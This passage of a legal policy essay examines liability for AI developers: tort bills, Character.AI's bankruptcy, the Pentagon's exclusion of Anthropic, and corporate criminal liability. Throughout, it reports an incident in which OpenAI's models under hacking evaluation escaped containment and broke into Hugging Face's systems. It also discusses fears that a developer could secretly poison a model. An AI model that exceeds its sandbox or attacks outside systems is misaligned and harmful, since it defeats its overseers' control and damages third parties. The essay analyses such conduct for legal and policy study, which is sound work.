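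The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shares the blame. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* stresses that the statute does not create strict liability. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, OpenAI could not use the defence that its models had acted on their own, but it could argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. The unauthorised internet access that its staff noticed in late May would weaken that argument.

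Developers can also try to shift the cost by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms do not bind people who never agreed to them. But if customers end up paying more of the damages, the developer has less reason to prevent mistakes that only it can fix.

### Proposals to go further

Weil warned in October 2026 that current law might hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main proposals to close this gap differ most in whether a careful developer would still have to pay.

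| Proposal | Fault required | What the developer could plead | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's strict liability with punitive damages | None for abnormally dangerous capabilities | That the model did not cause the harm, or that the risk of catastrophe was smaller than alleged; not reasonable care | Academic proposal |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | None, once harm passes a catastrophic threshold | That its model did not cause the harm, that the harm fell below the threshold, or that its own part was too remote; not reasonable care | Template for state legislatures, July 2026 |
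| AI Agent Accountability Act | Failure to add reasonable safeguards against hacking that the developer knew, or had reason to know, its agent could do | Reasonable safeguards, or no reason to know | Senate bill announced 1 October 2026; still a proposal in November |
| CLAIM Act | None | Not reasonable care | Discussion draft in the House, 7 October 2026 |

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act to address hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk, it would also cover businesses that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, and let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop violations. Its criminal provisions could apply to executives.

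Under the bill, a developer could not escape liability by refusing to test whether its agent can hack, because "reason to know" is enough. A developer that ran the tests and added sensible safeguards would have a defence even if a break-in followed, so the bill works much like negligence law. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, so it could hardly deny knowledge. A case against it under the bill would depend on whether its containment was reasonable.

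Hawley also sponsored the AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, which would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. It would allow claims for defective design, failure to warn, and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A business that only deploys a system could ask the court to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent.

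#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI's containment was careless. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the bill would also make it easier for third parties to sue. Trahan released it as a discussion draft, for comment before any formal introduction, according to Targeted News Service.

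#### The model bill on catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, limits strict liability to disasters. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make a frontier developer liable, without proof of fault, when its model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue individually or as a class. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full damages and could then seek a share from the others. A developer that released a model's weights, the numerical values that others need to run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

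The bill would also void contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability. A state attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when the harm involves critical infrastructure.

The Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect because a few companies hold the evidence. This is a serious objection to fault-based rules, though courts can order a defendant to hand over documents.

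The bill's threshold is also broader than its title suggests. The 100 deaths can add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so a widely used chatbot could pass the threshold through many separate incidents. Suppose a medical chatbot saved thousands of patients in a year but gave fatal advice to 100 others. Its developer would be strictly liable for all 100 deaths, and the lives saved would not reduce that liability. The bill would then produce the overdeterrence that Ramakrishnan fears, and would do so for everyday medical advice, even though the case for strict liability is strongest for rare disasters such as an engineered pandemic.

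### The dispute over chilling development

Opponents argue that wider liability would slow American AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, most Republicans on the subcommittee emphasised competition with China, and Joni Ernst said the country must not fall behind, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum urges Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits, and would spare developers liability when a third party misuses their tools.

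Some of the opposition is about who may sue. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) objects to letting for-profit lawyers enforce AI laws and argues that state law-enforcement officers already have the tools to protect the public. Private suits make careless developers more likely to pay, but they also bring more weak claims against careful ones. Leaving enforcement to attorneys general avoids many weak claims but relies on officials with limited staff and their own political aims.

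Supporters reply that liability changes how companies innovate but does not stop them from innovating. Hawley predicted at the hearing that companies would give more attention to how they train their models if they knew they would be liable. A summary of the AI LEAD Act from the Senate Judiciary Committee argues that companies could continue to develop beneficial systems but would have to prioritize safety when designing them. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that strict liability merely makes developers pay for the harm and risk they create, and that they would otherwise create too much of both.

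That last argument leaves out the benefits that a developer cannot charge for, and the argument about China can be read as giving an example of such a benefit. If an American lead benefits the whole country, developers capture only part of its value, and strict liability could stop releases that would be good for the country. Weil would presumably propose a subsidy again.

The objection applies less to a fault-based bill such as the AI Agent Accountability Act, although uncertainty about what a jury will consider reasonable could still cause excessive caution.

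The Trump administration opposes much new AI regulation but not liability as such. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety, and both he and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. Their position depends on existing law working, but Weil and other legal experts doubt that it works for autonomous agents.

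### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, before paying the families who settled in January. It was much smaller than the leading frontier developers. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but when it filed it listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It filed under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of the business or the settlement of its debts.

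Lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's collapse, but public evidence does not show that they caused it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Kentucky and Pennsylvania had sued, and 40 state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect young users and their data. According to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, the company named legal expenses as one cause, alongside the high price of computing power and AI staff.

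The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, or about $100 million a year. Mint attributes those losses to computing and staff costs. A year of such losses would have matched or exceeded all the company's listed liabilities, so it would have needed a great deal of new money even if nobody had sued. No published figure separates its legal bills from its other costs. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent* reported that the settlements with five families were neither final nor paid, so no large damages award forced the company into bankruptcy.

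The lawsuits may also have harmed the company indirectly. Its lawyer said staff had "lost faith in the company's trajectory", and by late summer management doubted that the company could survive the departures. Investigations and suits over children's deaths could plausibly drive away employees and investors, but so could years of losses. Google had also rehired the founders in 2024 when it licensed the company's technology.

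The families' agreed payment became a claim against a company that might not be able to pay everyone it owed. Bankruptcy can pause their suits against Character.AI, but it does not automatically end claims against a solvent co-defendant such as Google. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the technology and had already hired most of the staff. Character.AI also hoped to sell its chat platform, but its lawyer told the court in mid-October that nobody had yet made an offer, CNA reported. Creditors can claim a share of the proceeds of such sales, but not the engineers, who may be an AI company's most valuable asset and are free to leave before anyone wins a judgment.

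This is the judgment-proof problem at a modest scale. Anthropic, by contrast, has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, and could easily pay a $500 million judgment. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damages too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Future of Life Institute's bill is meant for harms of that size, but it does not require developers to hold insurance or enough assets to pay for them.

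## Exclusion from public contracts

A government can also pressure a company by refusing to buy from it. Losing future sales can hurt a developer that has injured nobody and owes no damages. In February and March 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from federal work after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic warned that the ban could cost it billions of dollars, thousands of times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

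### Debarment, self-cleaning and supply-chain orders

Ordinary exclusion from US federal contracts follows subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. An agency can debar a company for a set period, or suspend it during an investigation. It can act on a conviction, such as for fraud or bribery, or without one if there is evidence of a serious breach of a government contract, or of anything else grave enough to put the company's "present responsibility" in doubt.

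A company is presently responsible if the government can trust it with public money now. Officials therefore look at what the company has done since the misconduct, such as reporting the problem, compensating the victims, disciplining the people at fault and improving its controls. The regulation allows exclusion only to protect the government, not to punish the company. A developer that had misled an agency about a model's test results might avoid debarment if it admitted this, removed the managers responsible and let outsiders check its later tests.

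Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, public buyers must exclude a company convicted of certain crimes, including corruption and fraud, and may exclude one for grave professional misconduct or serious failures in an earlier public contract. The company can regain eligibility through "self-cleaning". It must pay for the damage or commit to paying, actively cooperate with investigators to clarify the facts, and take concrete steps to prevent further misconduct.

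A company that cooperates with a public buyer may have to give it evidence for a damages claim. In the *Vossloh Laeis* case of 2018, a public buyer asked a former cartel member for the competition authority's decision against it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the buyer could ask for the decision even though it was also suing the company for damages and could use the decision as evidence.

Supply-chain orders address the danger a product poses, so they require no past misconduct. Section 3252, a US statute that Congress drafted in 2010, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national-security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers a wider range of government technology. Under either statute, the official ordering an exclusion must find in writing that it is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure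 is reasonably available.

Section 3252 does not give the supplier the usual hearing before exclusion. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presumed that Congress left out the hearing because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no right to one. FASCSA normally requires notice and a chance to respond, but an agency can act first in urgent cases.

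| Route | Grounds | Usual length | How the company can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| US suspension | Adequate evidence of misconduct, while an investigation is under way | Up to 12 months, or 18 with an extension, unless legal proceedings begin | Rebut the evidence or show present responsibility |
| US debarment | Conviction, civil judgment, serious breach of contract, or another cause affecting present responsibility | Generally no more than three years | Show present responsibility |
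| EU exclusion | Certain convictions (compulsory); grave misconduct or poor performance, among others (optional) | Up to five years after a conviction, or three years after other misconduct | Self-cleaning |
| US supply-chain order | A risk that someone could sabotage or otherwise interfere with a product | No fixed end | Persuade the agency to reconsider, or win in court |

### Why the cost does not follow the harm

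The cost of exclusion depends mainly on how much a company sells to the government, regardless of the harm it has done. Suppose two developers mislead an agency in the same way and are each debarred for three years. One sells $50 million a year to federal agencies and loses up to $150 million in sales. The other sells $2 billion a year and loses up to $6 billion. A debarment of about four weeks would cost the second developer as much as three years costs the first. A third developer that sells chatbots only to consumers would lose nothing, however long the debarment lasted.

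Exclusion can overdeter one company and underdeter another from the same conduct. It may also lead developers that fear exclusion to protect themselves by doing less government work, even where their models would be useful to the public.

A developer loses more if the government's other suppliers also drop its product. Under the ordinary rules, contractors may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, but off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt, which could include a standard chatbot subscription. A FASCSA order instead forbids contractors to use the product "as part of the performance of the contract". According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether this covers an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. Some contractors may find it simpler to remove Claude everywhere, so the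 developer's loss depends partly on how cautious their lawyers are.

Large suppliers seem to suffer less than small ones. *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) found that news of a fraud case generally reduced a US military contractor's share price, but the largest contractors lost much less than the others. This fits the suspicion that the government is lenient with companies it cannot easily replace.

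Agencies sometimes exclude very large companies, but usually only in part and for a limited time. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units that had obtained a competitor's confidential documents, and moved about $1 billion of rocket launches to that competitor. It then waived the suspension for some launches it needed. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in 2012 over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but BP's existing contracts continued, and the agency lifted the suspension less than 18 months later.

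### The dispute over Claude's limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

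That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

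The Pentagon objected that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified in writing that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander would have good reason to object to such an arrangement.

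Officials became more worried when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the court record shows no sign that Anthropic tried to stop it. Even so, defence officials questioned whether they could rely on Claude during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a case for the government that does not depend on bad faith. He argues that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

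On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei to accept the clause by 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

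Hegseth signed formal designations under both statutes on 3 March. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors to stop using them in Pentagon work. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

Meanwhile, the government kept using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon relied on them in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Air Force similarly kept buying from Boeing while excluding it.

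### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts on 9 March, because each statute has its own route of review. On 26 March Lin blocked the February orders and the section 3252 designation while she considered the case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. From then on, contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it in other work.

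| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The February orders and the section 3252 designation | The FASCSA designation |
| Whose interference the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond before exclusion? | Yes | No, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
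| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The designation stands |

#### The California ruling

The Pentagon had justified the designations in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new version before use. The government did not contest this evidence, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

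Lin found nothing to support that fear. She reasoned that many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in having asked questions and publicly defended its terms. She also noted that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to order contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company.

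#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). FASCSA covers the risk that anyone could sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that Anthropic did so with "noble intentions" but found its motive irrelevant under the statute.

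The majority also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system dependent on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed (the opinion, quoted by MeriTalk), because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. Claude had refused some government requests. The example the government stressed in the California case was weak, because it came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The concern holds without that example, since a model trained to avoid a task may well avoid it at a bad moment.

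Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only hostile or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the secretary label any contractor a security threat for holding to a lawful term that he disliked.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that would cut off service over unpaid bills is now a supply-chain risk. The same reasoning could apply to every frontier model, since developers train all of them to refuse some requests. A secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security. But Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that both Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, had suggested at the hearing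 that AI's unpredictability was itself a reason for concern.

#### Was it retaliation?

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the Pentagon's decision to keep negotiating after Anthropic criticised its position in public. The D.C. Circuit took this as a sign that the failed contract talks, not the criticism, had caused the exclusion. Lin saw officials pursuing a deal in private while they punished the company in public. She noted that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and that Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

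The memo is strong evidence that publicity played a part. But Anthropic had also refused a term that the Pentagon now required in every AI contract, and that alone would have been reason enough to stop buying Claude. The refusal is a less convincing explanation for the order to agencies with no military role, or for the order to contractors to stop all dealings with the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026),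 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review advises that contractors must meanwhile treat the FASCSA order as binding, despite Anthropic's win in California.

### Predicted losses and actual growth

Anthropic's executives told the California court that if all the measures took full effect, revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50% to 100%. They expected the company's total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

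Very little of that loss would have come from the Pentagon's own contract. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year, which is roughly 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The larger danger was that other customers would leave. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the ban. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

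Anthropic then grew so fast that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. In September the D.C. Circuit cited a reported valuation of more than $900 billion as a reason to doubt that the designation had badly damaged the company's reputation. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares sold for $83 and closed at $97.17 on the first day. Press estimates of the company's market value around the listing ranged from about $1.3 trillion to almost $2 trillion.

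These figures show that the narrower exclusion, which has applied since the spring, did not cripple Anthropic. They don't show that its executives exaggerated, because their forecast assumed that the government-wide ban and the order to contractors would both stay in force. Lin blocked those measures after four weeks, which is why she gave little weight to the company's later growth.

Rapid growth can also hide a large loss. If exclusion had cost Anthropic $3 billion by the end of September, the loss would have equalled about 9% of the $33 billion it had taken in by then, and its revenue would still have grown very quickly. The company maintains that it has lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has tested that estimate. A smaller developer with slower growth, or one that sold mainly to defence contractors, might not have survived four weeks of the full ban.

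### A penalty for a safeguard

The government excluded Anthropic over limits that Anthropic considered safeguards and the Pentagon considered a threat to reliability. No accident with Claude led to the exclusion, and nobody claimed damages. By contrast, OpenAI has not lost its eligibility for public contracts over the Hugging Face incident. A developer looking only at its federal sales might conclude that a written restriction is more dangerous to it than a loss of control, although two cases involving different officials prove little about policy.

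Whether the exclusion overdeters depends on whether the limits do more good than harm. If Claude would sometimes pick the wrong target, a ban on using it for autonomous warfare saves lives, and penalising the ban discourages a precaution that society should want. If the limit could make a missile-defence system fail during an attack, it creates a serious danger, and the Pentagon is right to avoid the product. Neither court settled the question, because the D.C. Circuit left the balance of risks to the secretary and Lin needed only to decide whether the government had acted lawfully.

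The two sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Ending the contract would have dealt with much of the reliability problem at a modest cost to Anthropic, but it would have left Claude in products that contractors supply to the military. The FASCSA order removes it from those products. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the secretary could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system. That reasoning cannot justify a ban at the Treasury or an order that stopped a parts supplier from using Claude for its payroll. The argument that the sanction was excessive is therefore stronger for the February measures, which the California court struck down, than for the FASCSA order.

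Lin thought that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see. It is much less clear that this changed the terms other companies accepted. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February, before any designation, that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the ban. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". The January order on "any lawful use" had already set out what every developer would have to accept, so the other companies may have agreed to their terms because they wanted contracts, without fearing exclusion.

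Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. Both groups supported Anthropic, and they described fears more than changes that had happened. The ruling names no developer that dropped a restriction because of the designations.

Anthropic had not conceded by late November. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC on November 20 that the company was still a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits at issue in court, and RedState lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic has allowed.

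## Criminal conviction and corporate probation

Convicting a company is harder than barring it from federal work, which the government did to Anthropic without accusing it of a crime. A prosecutor has to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and most serious offences require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A company has no mind, so courts usually consider the state of mind of the people who work for it. When an AI system does the act, there may be nobody with a guilty state of mind.

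### How courts attribute a crime to a company

Under the US federal rule, a company is guilty of a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court first applied the rule to a crime of intent in 1909, in a case against the New York Central railroad. The rule can be harsh on careful employers. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025) recounts how managers at Hilton Hotels told a purchasing agent to stay out of an illegal boycott of a supplier. He joined anyway because he was annoyed with the supplier's representative, and the company was still found guilty.

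Some courts also add together what different employees knew, so a company can be guilty of certain offences even if no single person had a guilty mind. Such a court could treat OpenAI as having known about the warning that one of its teams had in late May, even though the staff who needed it never learned its significance. Other courts have questioned or limited this doctrine, and even where it applies, knowing about a warning is not the same as intending to break into anything.

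English law traditionally counted only directors, or people with similar authority, as the company itself. In 1971 the House of Lords overturned a conviction of Tesco over a misleading price because the store manager at fault was too junior to count as the company. For economic crimes such as fraud, a 2023 statute extended the rule to senior managers acting within their authority. Large companies still benefit from the rule, since their senior managers are rarely the ones who carry out an offence.

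Slabe points out that an AI system is neither an employee nor a senior manager. The criminal act is easier to establish than the state of mind. Dickinson Wright notes that a leading restatement of American agency law treats a computer program as the instrument of the person using it. Someone who deliberately sends an AI agent to hack a company is therefore guilty in the ordinary way, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

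Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the existing hacking statute reaches. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, would not use the present statute to bring a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity and AI lawyer, thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance, because after several break-ins developers know what their agents can do.

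Kajunju's argument supports a charge of recklessness better than one of intent, because knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that one is inside another company's server. Even recklessness can be hard to prove. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* notes that an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, although prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company.

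By contrast, a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had received repeated warnings, and the dogs had threatened people or other animals or been out of control in about 30 earlier incidents. Just Security concludes that criminal liability for the makers of a technology may depend on how predictable the harm was and how they responded to warnings. A prosecutor in a later case against OpenAI would probably use the company's admitted losses of control during tests the way Knoller's prosecutors used the earlier incidents.

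### Treating the AI as an employee

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in a report on the Hugging Face incident would make it read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed making much the same substitution in law.

Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, argues that companies answer for their employees because they control and benefit from what employees do, and are best placed to correct them. He argues that the same reasons apply to the algorithms companies run. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, therefore treats an algorithm as an employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. He warns that unless the law treats algorithms this way, companies can limit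 their liability by replacing staff with software.

OpenAI's models would probably meet this test. The company chose their task, safeguards and environment, and it profits from developing them. Its lawyers could argue that it had no substantial control over models that had escaped. But employees also disobey, and Hilton was convicted even though its employee had disobeyed instructions.

Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether people or algorithms caused it. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be difficult to prove because investigating frontier systems is complex and expensive. A first catastrophe might show no pattern. Prosecutors would also have to show that the AI's conduct met the definition of an existing crime.

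His remaining objection, the most relevant to overdeterrence, is that the employer rule ignores the quality of a company's safeguards, so under Diamantis's proposal a careful developer could be as guilty as a careless one. This resembles strict liability, but damages under strict liability can match the harm, while the consequences of a conviction, such as public condemnation and possible exclusion from government contracts, may far exceed it.

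### An offence of failing to prevent AI harm

Slabe would instead punish the company for its own failure to prevent harm. His model is section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes it an offence for a large organisation to fail to prevent fraud. The prosecution must prove that someone associated with the organisation, such as an employee, committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty, even if no director knew of the fraud, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

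Under Slabe's version, the prosecution would first have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. It would not have to show that the system knew or intended anything, or that anyone had committed another crime. Slabe proposes no figure for the threshold. A high one might exclude the Hugging Face incident, which did limited financial damage, while a low one could cover many everyday chatbot mistakes.

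The prosecution would also have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Slabe defines deployment to include internal use, so a company could commit the offence with a model it never released, such as OpenAI's research prototype. As he words it, the offence would not cover a business that only runs another company's model.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe says this is in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. He puts the burden on the company because it holds the evidence, and he expects the trial to examine its safeguards in public.

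The reversed burden matters in close cases. If the jury thinks the precautions are as likely to have been reasonable as not, it has to convict, whereas in an ordinary criminal trial it would have to acquit. Slabe believes that a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about, but there is no settled standard yet for containing a model whose abilities may surprise its makers. The UK government publishes guidance on reasonable procedures for preventing fraud. Until AI developers have similar guidance, they might choose precautions that are easy to document over ones that work better.

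Slabe finds American precedents in two Supreme Court cases, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), which upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees. An officer could be convicted without having taken part in the violation or known about it, but not if he had been powerless to prevent it. But the penalties were small. John Park, who ran a supermarket chain with a rat-infested warehouse, paid a fine of $250. Slabe acknowledges that the Supreme Court presumes that a crime requires fault when its penalties and stigma are severe.

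### The bills in Congress and Florida

The AI Agent Accountability Act would apply its negligence-like test for developers to criminal as well as civil liability. Before the bill was announced, Hawley described a narrower criminal test, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that would let prosecutors charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of crime. The announced bill also covers developers that only had reason to know, so something close to ordinary carelessness could become a crime.

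| Rule or proposal | Who or what does the act | What fault the law requires | Can a careful company avoid conviction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employer rule | An employee acting within the job | The employee's guilty mind, or sometimes the combined knowledge of several employees | Not through its precautions |
| English rule for economic crimes | A director or senior manager | That person's guilty mind | Yes, unless someone that senior is guilty |
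| Diamantis | An algorithm that the company controls and benefits from | A state of mind inferred from a pattern of harm | Not through its precautions, in Slabe's reading |
| Slabe | An AI system that the company developed and deployed | Failure to take reasonable precautions | Yes, if it proves that its precautions were reasonable |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (developers) | An AI agent that hacks | Missing safeguards, plus knowledge or reason to know | Yes, if its safeguards were reasonable |

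Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time", MeriTalk reports. Prison can deter an executive whose company is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause, and the executive cannot pass the sentence on to an insurer. But the executive would bear all of that risk and receive only a small part of a release's value. An executive unsure what a jury would consider reasonable might therefore turn down releases that would do more good than harm.

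*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* goes further and proposes punishing only the people whose decisions led to the crime, because fines on companies fall on shareholders, staff and customers. That would leave some acts by AI agents unpunished, since nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen the attack. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* predicts that the law will instead move towards holding companies responsible with little regard to whether any manager was at fault.

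Senator Hawley's GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or commit violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill in April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

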